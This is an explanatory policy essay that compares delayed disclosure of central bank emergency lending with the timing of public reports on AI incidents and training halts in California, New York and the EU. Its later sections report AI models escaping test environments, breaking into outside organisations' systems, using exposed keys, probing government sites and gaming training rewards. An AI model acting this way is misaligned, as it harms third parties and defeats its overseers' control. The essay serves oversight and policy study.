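Paul's comparison with company disclosure is awkward for a central bank because many of the banks it lends to must also tell their shareholders the truth. This conflict had already arisen in Britain in October 2008, when the Bank of England secretly lent to Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) and HBOS, two of the country's largest banks. HBOS first borrowed on 1 October and RBS on 7 October. Their combined loans peaked at £61.5 billion on 17 October, according to Plenderleith's *Review of the Bank of England’s Provision of Emergency Liquidity Assistance* (2012). RBS finished repaying that December and HBOS in January 2009.

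The Bank mostly lent Treasury bills, which the banks could exchange for cash, and took mortgages and other loans as collateral. It charged a fee of 2 percentage points. Because these were swaps of one asset for another, they did not appear on the Bank's weekly balance sheet. The Bank was already running a similar scheme for the whole market, so the extra Treasury bills attracted no attention. Plenderleith thought it remarkable that neither the press nor the market had detected such large loans. Prospect's *Mervyn turns a tidy profit* (2009) suggests the loans were less secret than that, reporting that people familiar with London's money markets were unsurprised when the Bank revealed them.

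Very few of the people who might have questioned the loans knew about them:

| Who | When they learned of the loans |
|---|---|
| The Chancellor of the Exchequer, who authorised them | October 2008 |
| A small committee of the Bank's board | October 2008 |
| The Bank's external auditors | February 2009 |
| The board's audit committee | May 2009 |
| The rest of the board, Parliament and the public | November 2009 |

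By 13 October the Bank had lent £51.1 billion without Treasury protection against losses, and the Treasury agreed to cover only amounts drawn after that date. Plenderleith later estimated that the Bank had around £2 billion of capital available to absorb losses. The board's membership changed considerably at the end of May 2009, so some directors probably left without learning of one of the largest risks in the Bank's history. Some members of the committee that sets interest rates did not know either, though Plenderleith doubted that this affected their decisions.

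By convention, a Chancellor who must keep a guarantee secret tells the chairs of two parliamentary committees in confidence. Chancellor Alistair Darling did not do this for an £18 billion guarantee, and Members of Parliament complained in UK Parliament's *Report on maintaining stability across the banking system released* (2010) that he had failed to notify Parliament of it for 13 months. The Treasury Committee was more sympathetic about the need for secrecy in *Treasury breached own guidelines on bank guarantee MPs say* (2010), but it thought Darling could have briefed the chairs orally and said it expected a proper briefing in future "whatever the circumstances".

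The Bank disclosed the loans on 24 November 2009, almost 14 months after the first one and 10 months after the last repayment. It had considered disclosing them in September and October, but was not confident that this would be safe. The National Audit Office planned to publish a report covering the loans on 4 December, which partly forced the decision. Financial markets barely reacted to the disclosure.

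Plenderleith, a former executive director of the Bank, reviewed the episode at the board's request and published his findings three years after the disclosure. He judged that the Bank had been right to lend and to do so secretly, and that waiting to disclose the loans had been reasonable. He noted that nobody he interviewed disagreed with the secrecy. Most of them, however, had taken part in the decisions or worked at the Bank. He also found smaller failings in the Bank's files. For example, the Bank had received no return on three of its four dollar loans to RBS. Taxpayers still gained about £175 million overall.

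### Did secrecy mislead Lloyds shareholders?

While HBOS was borrowing from the Bank of England, a rival bank, Lloyds TSB, was preparing to buy it. Lloyds shareholders voted on the takeover on 19 November 2008, six days after HBOS's emergency borrowing reached its peak of £25.4 billion. The Lloyds board knew of the emergency loan, but the 289-page document it sent to shareholders did not mention it. When the loan became public a year later, City AM's *Bank gave secret 62bn loan to HBOS and RBS* reported the Conservative MP Michael Fallon's complaint that Lloyds shareholders "were kept in the dark".

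Some 5,800 shareholders sued Lloyds's chairman and four other directors for about £385 million. In *Sharp and Others v Blank and Others* (2019), the High Court judge agreed that the document sent to shareholders should have disclosed HBOS's emergency loan, in terms that would not set off damaging speculation. According to the document, HBOS's own systems for managing its cash had seen it through periods of stress, but HBOS had in fact needed special help from the central bank. The judge also found that the directors should have disclosed a £10 billion facility that Lloyds itself had given HBOS.

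The shareholders still lost. 96 percent of the votes cast had been in favour of the takeover, and the judge found no real prospect that disclosing temporary loans would have switched the roughly 1.4 billion votes needed to change the result. The judge also rejected the argument that news of the loans would have made HBOS's share price collapse and wrecked the takeover. Experts on both sides thought the shares would have fallen by 15 percent at most, and neither bank's share price moved much when the press reported the Lloyds facility in November 2008.

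This seriously challenges the usual argument from Northern Rock. The judge noted that, unlike in Northern Rock's case, investors already knew that HBOS was in difficulty and that Lloyds was about to take it over, the authorities could have controlled the announcement, and the government was by then committed to supporting the banks. A court's view of what would probably have happened is weaker evidence than an actual disclosure, and the judge accepted that lenders would have reacted badly at first. Even so, the case suggests that prompt disclosure is less dangerous when it comes with a credible rescue.

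It also shows that late disclosure may do little for the people it was meant to inform. The shareholders learned of the loan a year after they had voted. Ten years after that, a court agreed that they should have been told, but they received nothing because they could not prove that they would have voted differently.

### What the Bank of England does now

After the 2009 disclosure, the Treasury and the Bank of England adopted a procedure with no fixed deadline for disclosure. As Plenderleith described it in October 2012, it applies when the Treasury guarantees an emergency loan. The Chancellor briefs the chairs of the Treasury and Public Accounts committees orally at the time of the loan. Every three months after that, the Chancellor and the Bank's governor discuss whether it is safe to tell Parliament, and therefore the public. Plenderleith recommended a similar review inside the Bank for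 loans without a guarantee.

He proposed disclosing a loan once the borrower had found a lasting way to survive without it and the financial system was stable enough to absorb the news. These two tests fit the danger better than a date set in advance. However, the people who approved the loan also apply the tests, and they can always find a reason to wait another three months. In 2009 the secrecy ended only because of an outside auditor's deadline.

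Britain and the United States therefore drew nearly opposite lessons from the crisis. Congress forced the Fed to name its borrowers, while Parliament made secret lending easier by ending the Bank's duty to publish its weekly balance sheet and the requirement to publicly register its claims on a borrower's assets.

### What the 2023 records added

The first major test of the American timetable came when the Fed published its records of the spring 2023 loans during 2025. Unlike the weekly totals, these records showed that First Republic had done most of the borrowing. *Learning from banks' 2023 borrowing from the Fed* (Huther and Gohel, 2025) found that borrowing by all the other banks had returned to its historical average within three weeks of Silicon Valley Bank's failure.

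They also tried to separate banks that needed money from banks that were testing their access to it, using signs such as a round-numbered loan or a very short term. They concluded that much of the borrowing, even that spring, was testing. Their employer, the American Bankers Association, has an interest in showing that the trouble was confined to a few banks, and the method can mistake a cautious bank for a needy one. But anyone can repeat the analysis with the public data.

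First Republic had already told investors about its borrowing, so the new information was the sequence of loans. It borrowed overnight until the end of March, then took a 90-day loan. On 21 April it repaid that loan early and took a new one due in mid-May. Huther and Gohel think this was probably because the Fed had reassessed the bank and its collateral. After a poor earnings report on 24 April, the bank also borrowed increasing amounts overnight until it failed on 1 May, owing the Fed $79 billion.

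The Fed recovered all of its money, but the failure cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $13 billion, which other banks had to cover. With these dates, unlike with the weekly totals, a researcher can investigate whether the Fed's late loans helped uninsured depositors leave at the insurance fund's expense. The loan records alone cannot settle this, because they do not show what the Fed's staff believed about the bank on 21 April or where the borrowed money went.

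### What a delay costs and what it preserves

The harm from delay depends on who needs the information. A historian loses little by waiting, but by the time the information is published, a legislator may have voted on a law without it and a shareholder may have sold at the wrong price. House members serve two-year terms, so at least one House election always falls between a discount window loan and the publication of the borrower's name.

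Officials may also have left office by the time the lending is disclosed. This was less of a problem after the 2008 crisis because Bernanke was still chairman when he defended the Fed's lending in 2011, and Mervyn King was still governor of the Bank of England in 2009, though some of the Bank's directors had left its board that May. Once a bank has repaid its loan, there is also little left to reverse, and critics can hope only for an explanation or a change in the rules.

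Compulsory disclosure, even years later, provides a complete record. Journalists usually learn of only a few loans from leaks, and a source may choose those to embarrass one bank or official. A legal duty to publish covers every borrower, including those nobody suspected. The record also makes research possible. Kleymenova could not have compared borrowers' share prices with those of similar banks without knowing the borrowers' names.

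The prospect of publication may also deter favouritism. An official who wants to help a well-connected bank knows that its name, interest rate and collateral will eventually appear beside everyone else's. This effect is plausible but hard to prove, because favours that never happened leave no record. But the Fed does not have to publish how it valued the collateral, so an official could hide a favour by valuing a bank's collateral generously and charging it the same rate as the others.

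### The case for a shorter delay

The British disclosure came ten months after the last repayment and did no visible harm, which suggests that two years may be longer than necessary. A delay of six or nine months from repayment would let Congress use the facts sooner, while more of the responsible officials were still in office. It would also never expose a bank that still owed the money. But by November 2009, RBS and Lloyds, which had absorbed HBOS, were partly state-owned, so their creditors had unusual protection. Creditors of a small bank without a government shareholder might react less calmly.

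A narrower change would be to publish a bank's loans soon after it fails, since a failed bank can no longer suffer a run. The details of First Republic's final loans weren't published until mid-2025, more than two years after the bank failed. The Fed's Chair already has a limited power to release such details early. But if only failed banks were named early, people would associate borrowing with failure even more strongly, which could harm other borrowers.

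The Fed could also publish interest rates and types of collateral within months while withholding names. If it had done so during the financial crisis, economists could have tested its claim about penalty rates before Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act. For very large loans, however, the amount alone might identify the bank, so the Fed would have to group or round the figures.

### The case for never publishing names

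Supporters of permanent secrecy can argue that auditors are better placed than the public to detect favouritism, because auditors can examine valuations and internal emails, which the Fed's published data leave out, without exposing a bank. In July 2011 the Government Accountability Office reported on the Fed's emergency programmes. According to the Fed's memo, the office found no material problems in their design or operation, and confirmed that borrowers had repaid the loans or were expected to. On this view, publishing names adds mainly embarrassment and misleading headlines, and may discourage banks from borrowing next time.

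Misleading headlines are a weak argument for hiding names, because the most misleading figure of 2011, $7.77 trillion, was a total that could be calculated without them. A better argument is that the prospect of publication may make banks more reluctant to borrow. Even a small effect of this kind could do great harm in a panic, though no study has measured it.

The strongest reply is the British case, where the Bank's board and the two committee chairs were supposed to provide confidential oversight, but most of the board and both chairs learned of the lending only when the public did. Confidential oversight fails if officials can choose not to inform the overseers. A fixed publication date is slow, but officials cannot quietly skip it. It also gives them a reason to inform auditors and legislators earlier, because those people will eventually find out what they were not told.

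## How is the disclosure of dangerous AI incidents timed today?

The main American and European rules on dangerous AI incidents set deadlines for telling the government, not the public. A developer must report a serious incident within days, usually in confidence, and none of the rules sets a date for publishing the full report. The developer mostly decides what the public learns and when. Researchers who find software flaws do often work to fixed publication dates, but AI is straining that system.

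### California: 15 days, in confidence

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier models", general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

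The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

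The first three require actual harm, so a developer can have a serious near miss and not have to report it to the state. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists the harm requirement among the changes legislators made to the bill. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover OpenAI's July 2026 incident, and that the law's author, state senator Scott Wiener, called this gap a mistake. That August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

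Developers file their reports through a confidential portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, the state's counterpart to FOIA. The Office of Emergency Services may pass them to the Legislature, the Governor or the federal government, but must first weigh the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety.

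The office must also give the Legislature and the Governor an annual summary with "anonymized and aggregated information". The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first as due on 1 January 2027. The summary resembles the Fed's weekly totals, except that no list of names follows later. Only a few companies train frontier models, so readers may still guess which one had an incident, much as traders guess which bank in Cleveland has borrowed.

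SB 53 also requires large developers to publish their safety rules and, with each new model, a summary of its catastrophic risks. They may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must say what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the unredacted version for five years, but they don't have to publish it afterward.

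Even a duty to publish on the day of release may not produce a complete document. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control.

### New York: 72 hours, from January 2027

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is not yet in force, and CIO Dive gives its starting date as 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law. They passed the changes in March 2026, and Hochul signed them on 27 March, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026).

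Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the state. The law firm Davis Polk says a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises the state's banks, will administer the law.

Accounts from the time of signing differ on when the 72 hours begin. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough to start them. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, quote a description under which they start once the developer has determined that an incident occurred. Under the second version, a developer could investigate for weeks before the 72 hours began.

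A federal rule could replace some of this reporting, because both states let officials approve a federal standard that developers may follow instead. Under California's law, that standard need not require any report to California, so the state could lose the information it needs for its yearly summary.

The White House has also tried to limit state AI laws. A December 2025 executive order relies on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The order does not itself repeal any state law. In October 2026, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) still listed California, New York and Illinois as having enacted such laws, and in November *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) examined how California should implement SB 53.

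### The European Union: two to 15 days

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents and possible remedies to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The risks these providers must address include cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

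A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, turns "without undue delay" into numbers. A company that signs the code must make its first report within a set time of learning that its model was involved:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

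The deadline for reporting a cyberattack is shorter than for a death, presumably because the attack may still be spreading. After the first report, the company must update the AI Office at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. A company that has not signed must still report without undue delay.

The AI Act requires officials to protect the confidential information they receive. The EU's law on access to documents also applies to the Commission, but allows it to refuse requests in order to protect commercial interests or an investigation.

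| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| What developers must report | Critical safety incidents, mostly those that cause harm | Critical safety incidents, in wording close to California's | Serious incidents |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay", or two to 15 days under the code |
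| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | The state, with an office in the Department of Financial Services running the scheme | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Public-records law | Reports are exempt | Trade secrets, at least, are exempt | Applies, with exceptions for commercial interests and investigations |
| What the public learns | Anonymous yearly summary, from January 2027 | Nothing before 2027 | No scheduled publication of reports |

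### Do these rules cover an order to stop work?

Neither state law provides for an emergency order to stop training or using a model. The EU comes closer, since Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply. This power covers models on the European market, so it may not reach a training run inside a company. Article 93 sets no date for telling the public about such a request.

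None of the three regimes guarantees that a confidential incident report will later be published in full. California exempts the report from its public records law with no time limit, and the AI Act's duty of confidentiality has no expiry date. The Fed's borrowers, by contrast, know roughly when the Fed will disclose their loans.

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department cited national security in ordering Anthropic to cut off access for foreign nationals. Anthropic withdrew two models, Mythos and Fable 5, on 12 June, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*. The order did not come under any of the three regimes, so their rules on reporting and confidentiality did not govern what the public would learn about it.

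### How OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, with some safeguards switched off. The models got out of the closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI identified itself as the source on 21 July. *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) gives both dates, and *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (Axios, 2026) describes the same sequence.

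OpenAI (2026) called its first account preliminary and added to it as the investigation went on. On 28 July it said that one of the models was a research prototype it had never meant to release, and that the model had since been deactivated and encrypted. It had also found a small number of cases in which models had used exposed passwords or keys for accounts on other services. In a longer technical report published later that summer, OpenAI described warning signs from before the attack. Its agents had begun using a piece of internal software in unexpected ways in May, and had caused an outage in early July.

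OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the dates:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April | Earliest of the incidents |
| 21 July | OpenAI's announcement |
| 23 July | Anthropic began its review and stopped all its cybersecurity tests |
| 24 July | It had identified three incidents |
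| 27 July | It notified the three organisations affected |
| 30 July | It told the public |

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which models had reached the internet because of a configuration error, then gained access to the systems of three organisations. The two organisations that Anthropic had been able to contact by 30 July had not noticed. The earliest incidents had gone undetected for about three months, and Anthropic found them within three days of OpenAI's disclosure. A confidential report from OpenAI to a regulator would have led to this discovery only if the regulator had warned other developers.

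Anthropic did not name the three organisations and withheld most of the transcripts to protect them. It promised to publish one lightly redacted transcript within a week and more when it could, but gave no date for the rest. It was also arranging for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to see all the transcripts.

Both companies also halted some of their work voluntarily. OpenAI committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and some were still closed at the end of August.

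Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, described these pauses and two earlier interruptions. In February, the company discarded three days of training after a model began to game its rewards. In April, it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of them. Anthropic disclosed the first interruption about six months after it happened and the second about four months after. SB 53 requires a developer to report an incident that meets its definition, but not a pause itself.

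### How the European Commission responded

In early September, Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported that the European Commission had sought information from several leading developers but had not identified them. The Commission then convened a special meeting of its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

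Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, spoke about the requests in Dublin on 14 October, again without naming companies. On the same day, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office had judged the documents insufficient.

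By December, a Commission spokesperson was naming the two companies and saying that officials were still assessing their replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The investigations could lead to fines of up to 3 percent of yearly sales. Rules in force since 10 August govern such cases, including the protection of confidential information, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

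The Commission withheld the companies' names, but a reporter identified them, as happened to Deutsche Bank when it borrowed from the discount window in 2007. Being named probably mattered less here, because both companies had disclosed the incidents themselves in July.

It is still unclear whether the AI Act covers the incidents. The act exempts research, and both companies' models were in testing at the time. But Stanciuc reports that, according to people familiar with the case, the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research.

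### What outside evaluators can publish

Some developers let outside evaluators see evidence that the public cannot. METR (2025) reviewed the unredacted version of a report by Anthropic on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. METR tried to mark each place where its conclusions relied on evidence it could not publish. Anthropic said that METR and an internal team both endorsed its assessment of the risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence.

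The marks show readers where they are relying on METR's judgement, but readers still cannot check the evidence behind it. On 20 October 2026, METR published a review of the section on misalignment in high-stakes settings from a later Anthropic risk report, dated August 2026. Misalignment means models pursuing aims their developer did not intend.

After the July incident, OpenAI also said that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research (a non-profit that studies AI safety), would assess its models' behaviour and publish their findings along with the terms and scope of their work. The terms help readers judge how independent such a review is. Axios reported that, by 1 September, two independent testing organisations had released their own analysis of what went wrong.

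SB 53 requires a large developer to state how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model's catastrophic risks. It does not specify what evidence the evaluators must see or when they can publish, so those decisions are left largely to the companies.

Anthropic said in September that it was setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, beyond the documents it issues with each new model. That could make the timing of disclosure depend less on individual decisions, but the company would still set the policy itself.

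### Coordinated disclosure of software flaws

In the July incident, OpenAI's models escaped by using a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. OpenAI followed a much older convention in reporting the flaw, telling that company privately so that it could prepare a fix.

In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a software flaw tells the maker privately, allows a fixed period for a repair, and then publishes the details. The secrecy gives users time to install the repair before attackers learn of the flaw. The deadline prevents the maker from ignoring the report, because the details come out whether or not a repair is ready.

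Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws in widely used software, gives the software's maker 90 days to release a repair. Suppose it reports a flaw on 1 March. If the maker has not released a repair by 30 May, Project Zero publishes the details that day. If the maker releases a repair on 10 May, Project Zero waits another 30 days, until 9 June, so that users can install it. When attackers are already using the flaw, the maker has seven days to release a repair.

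In July 2025, Project Zero began to publish some facts much sooner. About a week after reporting a flaw, it announces the maker, the product, the report date and the deadline, but withholds the technical details. Users know a problem exists and when they will learn more, but attackers get little help.

AI has made these periods riskier in two ways. First, an attacker may need much less time than the period allows. Virkkunen, in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, said that advanced AI can create a working attack "in just minutes or hours". Anyone can also look for the flaw by comparing the software before and after a repair, and an AI model that does this quickly makes the 30 days after the repair more dangerous for users who have not installed it. Second, as more people use AI to search for flaws, someone else is more likely to find the same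 one during the 90 days.

Second, software makers may receive more reports at once. OpenAI wrote in July that AI "is accelerating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities". When OpenAI reviewed the incident, its models found further flaws in the software they had escaped through, which it also reported to the maker. A large company may cope, but a small volunteer team that receives dozens of reports may be unable to fix every flaw within 90 days.

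Faster attacks are a reason to publish sooner, and a backlog of repairs is a reason to wait longer, so no single number of days suits both.

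## Would delayed disclosure suit an emergency AI halt?

A single two-year delay would suit most AI halts badly. Other developers may have the same fault and need to know within days. People exposed to the danger can also protect themselves without harming anyone else, unlike depositors in a run. But technical details that could help someone reproduce the danger may need to stay secret for months or longer. The case for disclosing the halt and these details on separate dates rests on an analogy with bank loans and does not describe an existing proposal.

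### What a halt might be

Most of the halts the public heard about in 2026 were the companies' own decisions:

| Halt | Stated reason | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, some work on its Astra model, August | The model's skill at cyberattacks | By 8 August |
| OpenAI, training of its most capable models, September | A research model got limited internet access | By 26 September |
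| Anthropic, initial training of its next model, November to January | Security and alignment needed to improve first | 30 November, during the delay |

The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) described the first halt, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explained it more fully about ten days later. The company had preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the "Critical" threshold for cyberattack skills in OpenAI's safety rules. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported the September halt within about a day. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported Anthropic's halt.

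Nobody can tell from this list how often companies stop in secret. Anthropic's two interruptions in early 2026 stayed private for months. The end of a halt can also go unreported at first. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI restarted training on 1 October but did not announce it until 23 October, so outsiders may have thought for three weeks the halt was still in force.

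Later halts might happen when a company reaches an agreed limit. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers set shared limits on how far AI can exceed human abilities, and pass each one only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. A company that reached a limit without those safeguards would presumably have to stop. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

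If a company halted training on reaching a capability limit, anyone who knew the limit could infer roughly how capable the model was. OpenAI favours measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, objects that Anthropic's models split text into more pieces than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per piece. Unless the companies correct for this, two companies could halt at the same score with models of quite different ability.

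Governments could also order halts. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a July statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the principles for legislation proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, include a speed limit meant to prevent AI from fully taking over the work of improving itself.

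### Could the details help someone reproduce the danger?

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads and causes harm or helps someone cause it. Bostrom was classifying harms, not making a general case for secrecy. Three of the types bear on halts:

- A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. The code a model used to escape its test environment would be one.
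- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. An example would be the news that models can hide their actions by altering a certain kind of log.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing people towards information that is already available, such as a known weakness that nobody had thought worth exploiting.

A regulator can avoid most data hazards by leaving the code out of its announcement. Idea hazards are harder to avoid, because even a one-sentence explanation of the halt may contain the idea. Making the explanation too vague for attackers to use may also make it useless to defenders.

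How long the details stay dangerous depends on whether anyone can repair the fault. During its September halt, OpenAI had AI agents attack its own defences and found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could have let an attacker run code on other people's systems. OpenAI told Brotli's maintainers, who released repaired versions and published a record of the flaw. If users repair half the remaining vulnerable systems each month, fewer than 2 percent are still exposed after six months.

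Secrecy was already imperfect in that case. Reuters reports that Brotli's maintainers had corrected the underlying error in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. Anyone who studied the change could have found the flaw months before OpenAI did.

A company might halt because of a danger that no public software update can fix, such as a new training method that makes its model good at designing pathogens. The method may become more dangerous over time, as computing gets cheaper and more groups can afford to use it. Other researchers may also discover it independently, and keeping it secret would then offer less protection. A disclosure date set in advance is a poor guide because the danger could last ten years, or secrecy could become useless within six months.

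OpenAI has described Brockman's idea of a "defenders window", a limited period when defenders can use advanced AI to strengthen critical systems before powerful means of attack become widespread. On this view, a delay is useful only if defenders, unlike the public, are told enough to act during it.

### Would rivals speed up?

The other main reason for secrecy is competition. A company that stops may lose its lead, and its rivals may rush to take advantage. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which all the companies might be better off slowing down, but any company that did so alone would put itself at a disadvantage.

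The best-known model of such a race is *Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds powerful AI first. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI avoids disaster.

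A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins safely, the losing team gets 1 minus its "enmity", a measure of how much it minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the leader's capability is 0.9, its rival's is 0.6 and their enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, its score is 0.3. The rival can win only by choosing safety below 0.3, which gives it an expected payoff just under 0.3. If it accepts defeat, it gets 0.5 in the 60 percent of cases without a disaster, for an expected payoff of 0.3, so it has no reason to cut its safety to win. If the leader were any safer, the rival would overtake it. In general, when both teams know the gap in capability, the leader's safety equals the gap divided by the enmity, up to a maximum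 of 1.

To illustrate the worry about announcing a halt, suppose that a halt lowers the leader's capability by 0.1. The gap shrinks from 0.3 to 0.2 and the leader's safety falls from 0.6 to 0.4, so the chance of disaster rises from 40 to 60 percent.

The model also supports secrecy more generally. Suppose two teams with enmity of 1 have capabilities that are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose a safety level of 0.5. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety level equals the gap between them, which averages one-third. Knowing the capabilities therefore raises the average chance of disaster from 50 to 67 percent.

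But this is an average. If the teams learn that the gap is 0.7, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.7 without falling behind, which is safer than if the teams did not know the gap. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, presents a later model in which knowing rivals' capabilities can lower or raise the risk, depending on the race.

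A real halt differs from the race in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, where teams choose a safety level once and cannot stop and return. Suppose a halt permanently removed one of three evenly matched teams. With enmity of 1 and no information about capabilities, the other two would raise their safety level from one-third to one-half because they would face less competition. An announcement that a rival has stopped could therefore make the others more careful, as long as they expect the rival to stay stopped.

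Rivals could also interpret the announcement in different ways. They might take a halt as a sign that the leader is in trouble and they can catch up. They might equally have concluded from the August halt that OpenAI had an AI system powerful enough to frighten it, and that they were further behind than they had thought. In the theoretical model, teams learn nothing about their own systems from another team's fault, so the model leaves out the main benefit of a warning.

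Secrecy also cannot recover the time lost in a halt. A company that is three months ahead and stops for six weeks loses half its lead. Disclosure adds to the harm only if it leads rivals to do something they otherwise wouldn't, such as cutting their safety tests. Rivals have less room to respond if they are already working as fast as they can.

The events of 2026 give little sign of a rush, though most of the evidence is executives' statements. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's August slowdown with the view of Meta's Mark Zuckerberg that the real danger is concentrating AI in a few companies. But *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on 12 September the four biggest developers all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. OpenAI says its September halt came "at a real competitive cost", but Constantin does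 not report how much of that came from lost time and how much from publicity.

### The case for telling people at once

When one AI developer finds a fault, its rivals may have the same one. Anthropic looked for incidents only because OpenAI had announced its own in July, and it found that its models had broken into three organisations' systems. Developers train similar models in similar ways and often use the same software, so a weakness at one company is fair evidence of a weakness at another. If OpenAI had kept its incident secret for two years to protect its lead, Anthropic might have gone on testing with the same configuration error.

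People outside the companies also need to protect themselves. Reuters reported that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. In one incident, Condon writes, the agents found keys that software developers use to get data from the Department of Education. They gathered only public information, but an organisation that isn't told a key has been exposed won't know to replace it, and another intruder could use it.

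A company that protects itself by changing its passwords or repairing its software also makes an attack less likely to spread to others. This is a basic difference from a bank run, in which people protect themselves by withdrawing their money and so endanger the bank.

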